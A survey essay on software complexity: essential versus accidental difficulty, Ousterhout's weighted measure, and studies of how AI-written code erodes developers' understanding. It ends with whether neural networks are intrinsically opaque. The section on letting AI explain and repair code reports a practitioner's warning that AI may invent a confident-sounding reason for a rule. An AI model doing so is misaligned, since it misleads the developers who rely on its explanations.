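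Anyone can count how many modules rely on a storage format, but the number matters only if someone will want to change the format. Similarly, a tax rate repeated in forty places does little harm if it never changes. Applying Parnas's rule therefore requires information about the program's future that isn't in the code, although it requires no theory of how programmers think.

### Essential and accidental complexity

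Modules can make a difficult task manageable, but some of the difficulty may come from the task itself. In a 1986 paper, the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into *essential complexity*, which comes from the problem, and *accidental complexity*, which comes from how people solve it. For example, a payroll program must follow the tax rules whatever language the programmer uses, but an awkward language adds work that the rules don't require.

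Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single new technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up a fraction a of their effort, removing them all makes programmers faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

If half of programmers' effort is accidental, eliminating that half would let them work twice as fast. They could work ten times as fast only if at least nine tenths of their effort were accidental, and Brooks doubted that this was still true.

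This argument depends on telling the two kinds of complexity apart. CS 61B's *27.2 Complexity*, a course text, calls them unavoidable and avoidable, and describes the avoidable kind as what programmers can address through their choices. What they can avoid depends on their tools and on which decisions they are allowed to make.

Requirements can make software more complex than it needs to be. On one NASA mission, a scientist required "99% data completeness", so the software team built a system with backup parts and fast fault detection. To the team, this complexity was essential. When someone later questioned the figure, the scientist quickly relaxed it. The extra complexity turned out to be avoidable, but only by someone with the authority to change the requirement. In a 2006 paper, Ben Moseley and Peter Marks defined essential complexity by the problem as the users see it, so their definition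 explicitly depends on an observer.

A defender of the intrinsic view can reply that a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, makes the line between essential and accidental complexity clear. Essential complexity is then the complexity of the simplest program that meets the specification, and the rest is accidental. This definition is coherent, but it has the same difficulty as Kolmogorov complexity, because programmers usually can't tell whether they have found the simplest program. They also need a measure of "simplest". The shorter of the two functions for the number of days in a month, for example, is probably harder to read.

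In the 2011 talk *Simple Made Easy*, Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, points out that programs on the same machine compete for memory and processor time. This competition is hard to classify because no customer asks for it, so it isn't part of the problem, but programmers can't simply choose to avoid it.

NASA's team used the terms "essential functionality" and "incidental complexity" instead. They reasoned that a required function need not be complex, and that designers make their choices deliberately, not by accident. Essential functionality can move from software to hardware or to the ground, but it disappears only if someone drops or reduces a requirement. The distinction helps in deciding who can remove a difficulty, even if we can't draw it from the code alone.

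### Difficulty weighted by time

John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, defines complexity in *A Philosophy of Software Design* as whatever in a system's structure makes it hard to understand and modify. A system's overall complexity is

C = Σ c_p t_p,

where c_p is the complexity of part p and t_p is the fraction of their time that developers spend on it. *Overview of Software Complexity* (si1w, 2026), a reader's notes on the book, calls the formula crude. It gives no unit for c_p, but invented scores are enough to show how it works.

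Suppose a shop's program has difficult tax rules scattered through the pages that handle orders. A programmer moves them into a separate module, which is hard to understand but rarely needs attention.

| Part | Difficulty before | Share of time before | Difficulty after | Share of time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order pages | 20 | 90% | 5 | 85% |
| Tax module | – | – | 40 | 5% |
| Sales reports | 5 | 10% | 5 | 10% |

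Before the change, C = 20 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 18.5. Afterwards, C = 5 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 6.75. The difficulty scores now total 50 instead of 25, but C has fallen by almost two thirds. *Clippings from A Philosophy of Software Design* (dsdshcym, 2019) includes the book's advice that isolating complexity where nobody will see it is almost as good as removing it.

Now suppose a new tax law forces the developers to spend half their time on the tax module and only 40% on the order pages. C rises to 22.5 before they change a line of code. Ousterhout's measure is therefore relational in two ways, because c_p reflects how hard developers find each part and t_p reflects how much of their time they spend on it.

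The shares of time in the formula add up to one, so C is the average difficulty of an hour's work and doesn't count how many hours the work takes. Developers can lower it by spending more time on easy parts, without making any part easier. Code that nobody touches adds nothing to C, but on a spacecraft it may include the routines that respond to a rare fault. Someone checking the software for safety has to understand those routines and so needs a different set of weights.

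Ousterhout gives more weight to readers of code than to its writers. The review *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (Brikman, 2025) concludes that code is complex if other developers think it is. This is good advice for a programmer whose colleagues complain, but it is too strong as a definition because readers can be wrong about their own understanding, as some were in the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues.

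### Simple and easy

Hickey tries to separate complexity from what readers find difficult. The word *simple* comes from roots meaning "one fold", the opposite of the interweaving in *complex*. Hickey calls software simple if its parts are not intertwined, and considers this objective because a programmer can look for the connections. Hickey uses *easy* for what is near to a person, such as a tool already on their computer, a language they know or a task within their abilities. For example, Hickey finds German hard to read, but that doesn't make it unreadable.

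Something can be easy without being simple. Most programmers learn early on to store a value under a name and change it later. Suppose two parts of a shop's program both change a stored total. One takes off a discount of $10, and the other adds 20% tax. With a price of $100, the customer pays

(100 − 10) × 1.2 = $108

if the discount comes first, and

100 × 1.2 − 10 = $110

if the tax does. Each part is familiar and takes one line, but nobody can predict the final price without knowing which runs first. Hickey says that changeable values of this kind intertwine a value with time.

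Dividing a program into modules doesn't necessarily remove such connections. Hickey describes code that looks well organised until someone discovers that one part assumes another will never return the number 17. The two parts can be in separate files, but a person changing one still has to know about the other.

Complexity is intrinsic to a program in at least one sense. The order in which the program applies a discount and tax affects the price no matter who reads the code, and anyone can check this by running it both ways. Training can help a programmer notice this dependence but can't remove it.

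However, people still have to decide what counts as one thing. A shopkeeper may see "work out the price" as a single job, while an accountant wants to keep the price and the tax separate. Cook, a mathematician and consultant, objects that simplicity is relative to a context. In Hickey's context of programming languages, Cook thinks it may be fairly objective to call one construction simpler because it does less. For example, parentheses in Mathematica only group things, while in some versions of Lisp they also call functions.

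Hickey's objection to intertwining also refers to people, who can think about only a few parts of a program at once. Each connection forces them to consider another part. He compares this to juggling. An average juggler can manage three balls and the best perhaps nine or twelve, but nobody can manage a hundred. On this argument, the connections are in the program, but the harm they do depends on the limits of whoever has to understand it.

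Hickey thinks the limits of human understanding vary little from person to person compared with the complexity people can create. If so, a single complexity score might serve for all human readers, even if complexity is relative to human understanding. But what someone already knows changes how much they can treat as one thing. Like a chess master looking at a position, an experienced programmer may see a familiar group of connected parts as one unit, at least until one of them behaves unexpectedly.

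### The cost of tangled code at one company

If the design rules are right, work will go worse where parts depend on one another through long chains. Sturtevant (2013) tested this in the MIT doctoral thesis *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, using eight successive releases of a commercial product from a company given the pseudonym "Iron Bridge". The product's C++ code grew from 5.6 to 7.2 million lines over the period.

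Sturtevant first mapped which files used which others. If file A uses B and B uses C, A depends indirectly on C, so a change to C may affect A. For each file, Sturtevant counted how many files it depended on and how many depended on it, directly or through a chain. *Peripheral* files had low counts in both directions, and *core* files had high counts in both. The core grew from 35% of the files in the first release to 49% in the eighth.

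Core files needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral files of the same size, age and cyclomatic complexity that had undergone the same amount of other work. Cyclomatic complexity also mattered, and core files where it was high needed about eight times as many fixes as peripheral files where it was low. Counting branches inside a file therefore gives different information from tracing connections between files. A programmer who opens a core file may find clear code and no sign that the file belongs to a loop of dependencies running through half the system.

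To study productivity, Sturtevant followed 178 developers and compared each person's output in different releases. This matters because the best developers might get the hardest files. The statistical model predicted how many lines a typical developer would add or delete in one release:

| Kind of work | Entirely outside the core | Entirely in the core | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 5,359 | 3,594 | 33% |
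| New features and other work besides bug fixes | 10,655 | 6,083 | 43% |
| Bug fixes only | 2,815 | 1,567 | 44% |

The thesis's summary gives a drop of 50%, larger than any of these. Sturtevant argues that developers in the core also have to spend more of their time fixing bugs, which produces fewer lines than writing new features. That is plausible, but the figure for the usual mix assumes the same share of bug fixing everywhere, so a third is the better-supported estimate. Lines of code are also a rough measure of output, since a careful five-line change in the core may be worth more than fifty lines elsewhere.

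The staff turnover result is the most striking and the least certain. In the model, a developer who worked entirely outside the core had a 2% chance of leaving the company during the study or the four years after it, while one who worked entirely in the core had a 31% chance. But only 17 of the 108 developers in this analysis left, and the 95% range for the higher figure runs from 15% to 51%. Sturtevant suggests another explanation, that the best developers may work in the core and get the best offers from other companies.

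Sturtevant calculated the scores from the code alone, and they predicted costs that managers care about. This is good evidence that an intrinsic measure can be useful within one company. It doesn't show that the measure works equally well for every reader, and Sturtevant suspects that complexity affects new and experienced developers differently. Sturtevant also didn't test how well the developers understood the files, so we can't separate poor comprehension from other causes of delay, such as coordinating with more colleagues.

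The thesis also can't show that the tangled connections caused the costs. The core may contain the product's hardest functions, which would need more repairs however well they were arranged. Customers may also use those functions more and so report more of their bugs. Comparing each person with themselves across releases removes stable differences in skill, but not differences in their tasks. A better test would measure the same functions before and after a reorganisation. Iron Bridge began splitting its code into modules after the eighth release, too late for the thesis to measure the effect.

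## What happens to understanding when AI writes the code?

Advice on software design usually assumes that somebody wrote the program and, in doing so, worked out how it solves its problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this understanding, which he called a *theory*, is the main product of programming, rather than the program text. Programmers who have a program's theory can explain why each part is the way it is and see how a new demand fits in.

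A program dies, in Naur's sense, when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It can still run and produce useful results, so the death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

In one of the few cases Naur gave as evidence, programmers who looked after particular installations of a large system regularly ran into difficulties, although they had its documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. They had misunderstood the documentation, and the producer's own programmers cleared up the problems easily. Both groups were dealing with the same system, but one found it much harder. Naur thought that no document could contain the whole theory, though a defender of the intrinsic view could reply that better documentation would have closed the gap. A few cases can't establish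 Naur's claim, but they show that skilled people with the program text and its documentation can still lack something the original team has.

In the past, most programs without a living theory had once had one. Now a developer can ask an AI tool for a change, see that it works and approve it, although no person has ever worked out the change. The developer responsible for that code may be in much the same position as Naur's installation programmers from the first day.

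### Names for missing understanding

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to a debt, because a team that ships it early works more slowly later. The comparison became known as *technical debt*, and newer terms extend it to what people know. A team has *comprehension debt* when it has put off understanding working code and will need that understanding later. Researchers often apply the term to individuals. Alakmeh and colleagues, for example, use it for the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand.

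*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses *cognitive debt* to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding. It uses *intent debt* to mean the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI tools need to change a system safely.

Suppose an AI tool adds a rule to a shop's program to stop customers combining two discounts. A programmer who accepts the rule without working out how it operates takes on comprehension debt. If nobody on the team can explain the pricing after a year of such changes, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody recorded whether the rule came from a manager, a supplier or a guess by the AI tool, the team has intent debt.

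Other writers use "cognitive debt" differently. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used it for weaker mental engagement in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their current or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, the debt depends on the task as well as the people, so code that nobody will ever have to change, check or explain carries no debt, however poorly everyone understands it.

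Storey describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course that, by the eighth week, could hardly change its product without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The code may have been messy too, so we can't tell from this case how much each problem contributed.

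### Finding errors in code people had just produced

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment that measured this kind of debt directly. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers with at least basic knowledge of Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each participant worked alone to write the code for one task, produced the code for another by chatting with a language model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and in what order.

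The researchers did not tell participants that a comprehension test would follow, so that they wouldn't study their code harder than usual. After the code passed a set of tests, an experimenter put four errors into each participant's two solutions, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, and five into the unfamiliar solution to the third task. Participants then looked for the errors in all three solutions without running the code or looking anything up.

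| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and participants. By this estimate, people needed 22% less time per error in code they had written than in code they had generated, with a 95% range from about 1% to 38%. The difference between generated and unseen code was larger and much more certain.

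Participants took 14.5 minutes to produce the generated code and almost 25 minutes to write code alone. They therefore saved about ten minutes but spent half a minute longer on the search, so about twenty such searches would use up the time saved. They also missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In real software, dealing with a missed error could take far more than ten minutes.

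The comparison between generated and unseen code gives the most direct evidence about the observer's role, because a language model had also written two of the three unseen solutions, so readers in both conditions were often looking at similar code. Those who had prompted for the code, judged it and integrated it found errors about twice as fast as those who had not. The comparison between self-written and generated code is harder to interpret, because people may have written simpler solutions than the model did. To separate the effect of having written the code from the effect of its simplicity, the researchers would also have needed people to search one another's handwritten code.

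Memory accounts for part of the advantage. Participants said they found 59% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with only 34% of those they caught in generated code. The test therefore measured recall as well as comprehension. Participants also took it in the same session, on a single method, so the effect could be larger or smaller after months of work on a big system. The model was fairly small, and participants used it through a chat window. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect, or might leave them with even less to work out.

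Participants' ratings of their own understanding predicted how fast they found errors, whereas self-assessments were poor in the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues. Still, 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported no difference in understanding between their own code and generated code. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who stopped once the tests passed and left any problems for later.

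### Students and developers with AI assistants

A *coding agent* edits a project's files itself, so its users can write even less code than people who copy it from a chat. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students all built a web game similar to noughts and crosses, then answered 12 questions from memory about their own code, such as which functions it contained and how changing a certain line would affect the page.

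The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code considerably less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the code each student started with. That adjustment helps explain the result, but in practice students who use the agent get both the better code and the weaker understanding, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out.

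The memory loss can last beyond the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who did not. Right after the session, 24% of the AI group and 4% of the others could not recall any line of their own code. In a later test, the figures were 41% and 4%.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. They averaged 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who worked without AI, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

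Two smaller experiments that Oertel and colleagues review had less clear results. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, although participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had it. Qiao and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved participants' performance when working on an existing program but not their comprehension of it. The experiments had 21 and 15 participants, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

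### What teams say they lose

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners, to find out what happens in ordinary work. The writers describe teams that can't explain code they have already approved and engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. Some report that a few people end up doing all the work that requires deep knowledge. One contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does.

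Many of the remedies make people do some of the work that AI has taken over. Some teams refuse to merge code that its author can't explain, and one proposal has an agent quiz developers and block the change until they answer correctly. Other remedies are to keep each change small enough to review in one sitting, write down the reasons for decisions, or have developers walk colleagues through code they did not write. Several writers would let AI work freely on prototypes but keep people closely involved in code that handles payments or deletes data.

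These accounts show what worries practitioners, not how common the problems are. The number of articles peaked the month after Storey, who also co-wrote the review, published an influential post on the subject. The reviewers left out articles that merely repeated the post, but the other writers may still have learned from it what to look for.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) compared what developers said with what they did. Of 116 developers surveyed in Bangladesh, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they didn't understand afterward, and only a quarter said they read every generated line thoroughly before running it. The researchers also watched 14 developers build an application and, partway through, asked them to explain, fix or change part of it.

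Some developers went straight to the right file, while three could not find it. The quick ones had usually written the critical code themselves or made a point of reading the generated code. Two others were just as quick although they had typed almost none of the code. Their teams gave the AI tool a shared file of instructions that made it arrange code in a way they already knew, so they could rely on familiar patterns as chess masters do. The result is tentative because there were only 14 developers, but it suggests that a team can keep some of its understanding by controlling how AI-written code is structured.

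### Twice the changes at one company

If software quickly became unworkable once people no longer understood it, a company that let AI write most of its code should soon run into trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

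The company reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the rate by between 1.5 and 2.1. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

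Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that *reverted*, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence that developers who don't write their own code won't immediately fill a product with broken changes. It comes from nearly 200,000 pull requests at a real company, whereas the experiments on comprehension used small exercises.

Lost understanding may not show up in reverts, however, because someone has to notice a change is wrong before undoing it. If an AI tool writes code that applies tax before a discount instead of after it, some customers pay too much and nothing crashes. A team that no longer knows which order is right has no reason to revert the change. Even when developers find such an error, other code may already depend on it, so they may fix it with a new change instead of reverting it.

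The company's bug fixes did increase faster than its other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 2.6 times as many fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records showing whether the fixes were for faults in old code or in new AI-written code.

Another limit is that much of the AI-authored code was less than six months old when the study ended, because the share of AI-authored changes rose most steeply after November 2025. Naur's dead programs also kept working until someone needed to make a change that required the theory. He et al. say they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out harm to maintainability.

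Also, fewer people were learning about each change. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. An automated review can catch an error, but unlike a colleague's review, it doesn't leave a second person on the team who knows the code.

The pattern in open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have caused it.

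### Complexity scores in open-source projects

AI tools may also make the code itself more complex. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used the same kind of analysis as the company study to compare open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. It found that Cursor increased development speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term.

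Metrics can detect this drawback, although their scores also tend to rise with the amount of code. But he and his colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain.

Neither result measures comprehension debt. AI could produce short, well-organised code that has low complexity scores but that nobody on the team has read, or tangled code that its owner has studied carefully. Storey expects AI tools to reduce technical debt in some cases while cognitive debt grows, because they can tidy code faster than people can learn how it works. In those cases, a team that tracked only complexity scores would see an improvement.

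### Letting AI explain and repair the code

Perhaps people no longer need to understand most code. Long before AI, managers trusted staff whose work they could not do themselves, and programmers used libraries they had never read. If an AI tool can explain a program whenever someone asks and repair it when it fails, the knowledge that Naur's programmers carried in their heads may be unnecessary.

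*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams et al., 2026) describes a version of this idea, based on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of 80 more. In what the paper calls *regenerative software*, a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and has AI rebuild the code when necessary. Comprehension debt on the old code would then hardly matter, because nobody would have to maintain it. Companies already have agents write much of their code. The paper cites a report by Anthropic that its agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own codebase as of May 2026.

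The relational view partly supports this reply. If a person's task changes from editing code to deciding what a program should do, the details of the code no longer add to the program's complexity for that person. But someone still has to understand the specification and judge whether it is complete. If the shop's rule on combining discounts exists only in the old code, a rebuilt program can omit the rule and still pass every test.

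Explanations have a similar limit. An AI tool can work out from the text what the discount rule does, but if nobody recorded why the shop has it, the text may not contain the reason. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may then invent a confident-sounding reason.

Whether explanations leave lasting understanding seems to depend on how people use them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who delegated the coding scored below 40%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Contractor and Reyes's trial outside programming, in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated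 among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they lost access to it.

Balepur and colleagues found no such benefit when students asked the agent to explain the project. The six who did so answered 64% of the questions about their code correctly, slightly less than students who pasted the requirements into their prompts. Every student in the agent group also received summaries of the agent's edits. Those who approved the edits file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average.

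In all of these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI. Those who ask for explanations may be more curious or know more to begin with, or they may ask because they are already lost. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning developers to study an AI's explanation of new code, work out the code themselves, or do neither, and then asking all of them to change the code months later without help.

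## Is a neural network opaque in itself or only to us?

The AI tools that write and explain code are themselves programs that nobody wrote in full. Some companies publish the weights of their language models, so anyone can download and inspect every number in them. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights. A person reading one per second would need about a thousand years, but a computer can display any of them immediately. It can also record what every artificial neuron does while the model generates a sentence. Even with all this information, engineers often can't explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

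Researchers can inspect a neural network and still not understand it. On the intrinsic view, this is because the network itself is very complex, whereas on the relational view, it is complex for observers with human lifespans and memories, and perhaps only until they find a better way to describe it.

### Opaque to a person at a time

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of *epistemic opacity*, which Beisbart (2021) examines in detail in *Opacity thought through*. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The formula for the days in a month is opaque to a reader who hasn't yet worked out what `month / 8` does, but it may stop being opaque to that reader a minute later. A calculation with a billion billion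 steps is essentially opaque to any human, because nobody lives long enough to go through them.

Even permanent opacity is relative to a kind of observer. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human or to a scientist of average ability. Some philosophers disagree and argue that some opacity comes from the computational method rather than from its users' limits.

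Beisbart also objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If they are the few large stages of a simulation, a scientist may know them all, in which case the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a clearer test, under which a computation is opaque if nobody can check it by hand. Beisbart thinks this leaves something out. He imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who has checked every calculation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not know which earlier values caused this, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

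Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a matter of degree. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. For example, a British climate model predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists knew the equations and the starting conditions, and could make a good case that the program solved the equations correctly. But they couldn't work out in their heads which change to its treatment of clouds would have given 0.32 metres instead. Running the model again is slow, since even a low-resolution version took about four hours on one type of processor to simulate one month. At that rate, 110 years would take about seven months.

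By this standard, a language model is in one respect less opaque than a climate model, since anyone can change a word in the prompt and see a new answer within seconds. But someone who has collected a thousand answers this way understands the model only if they can predict its answer to the next prompt.

### Ordinary science

If a process is opaque whenever someone doesn't know every relevant step, much of ordinary science is opaque too. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials, even when the simulations were inscrutable in practice. Scientists also use instruments without knowing much about how they work. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that relying on AI in science poses no new problem of this kind, and its example is AlphaFold2, a neural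 network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The objection shows that opacity is not unique to neural networks. It also fits the relational view, because a hospital scanner can be opaque to the doctor who reads its images and clear to the engineer who designed it. But a neural network may be opaque even to its designers. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, to whom *Of Opaque Oracles* replies, argued that nobody may understand everything a network learns during training. Whether people can safely rely on the network is a separate question.

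### Three kinds of transparency

People can also know one thing about a program and not another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

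Someone can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found mistakes in the code only when they compared the results. A telescope on a high-altitude balloon can run a program that its operators understand perfectly and still record false data because cosmic rays have flipped bits in its memory.

Engineers understand the procedure that trained a neural network, but they usually don't know the algorithm that the network learned. Given an image and the weights, an engineer can trace every neuron's response and find out how the network will classify the image. As Creel explains, this doesn't tell the engineer how much each neuron contributed or why another network would have classified the image differently.

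### Stepping through a model

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a practical test in 2016. In the version that Creel discusses, a model is *simulatable* if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A formula that predicts an apartment's price from its size and number of bathrooms passes easily. Qwen3-32B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a person doing one operation per second would take about 2,000 years to produce one token.

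Creel objects that following one calculation doesn't make a whole model transparent. A program might be easy to follow when it immediately prints an error message but very hard to follow on other inputs. A person would have to know how its parts fit together to predict what it does with those inputs.

Even models small enough to simulate differ in how well people can use them. In 2019 Isaac Lage and colleagues gave people short sets of if-then rules, such as rules for recommending medicines to an imaginary alien. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing the alien's symptoms would change it. Introducing new concepts slowed people down more than adding lines did, and repeating terms had the least effect. Questions about changed symptoms were the hardest, which fits Beisbart's emphasis on knowing what would have happened otherwise.

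Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either its full formula or only its inputs and predictions. All versions made the same predictions. People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely.

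One of the last apartments had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting this mistake than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they drew participants' attention to an apartment's odd features in the fourth experiment, the disadvantage disappeared. Showing people the formula therefore made one task easier and another harder, although the model's predictions had not changed.

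### Three concepts in two neurons

A person who can't step through a large network may still be able to describe it in bigger pieces. The obvious pieces are its neurons, each of which outputs a number, called its *activation*, for a given input. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

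The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept by a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with these activations:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−½, √3/2)
boat = (−½, −√3/2).

The test for a concept multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. When the picture contains only a cat, the test for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give −½, so only the right concept has a positive score. The same works for cars and boats. But the first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so someone who studies it alone will find no single meaning. The scheme also fails when all three appear together, because their activations cancel to (0, 0). It works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

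Someone who knows the three combinations can replace the two mixed numbers with three new ones, only one of which is usually positive. Researchers look for such combinations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. If x is a list of activations, the autoencoder calculates a longer list of *features* f and tries to rebuild x from it:

f = max(0, Ax + b)
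x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂, and the second penalises large or numerous features, so most features stay at zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions with more errors.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features and found many features that people could interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

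This change of description makes a network's state at a given moment look much simpler, although no weight has changed. But much of the complexity has moved into the dictionary, since a reader needs to know what the 34 million features mean. As with effective complexity, the result also depends on researchers' choices, here the number of features and λ. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common automatic measures, so a tidy list of features doesn't prove that the network learned them.

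### A return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron seemed to mix two concepts because of how researchers described it.

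The main evidence in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* comes from language models. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

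Cammarata says many of the remaining mixtures arise because a neuron takes on jobs related to its existing one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the final neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

The two projects studied different models with different criteria, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much observers have improved. The results for Inception v1 also combine two changes. Cammarata reinterpreted the original network, which changed its description, but also trained new versions with a better architecture, which changed the object. In these versions, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also says that the exact percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one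 job or two. Linguists face the same problem when counting the parts of a grammar.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more systematically on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which passes each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called *experts*. For each piece of text, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero. The model's *loss*, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

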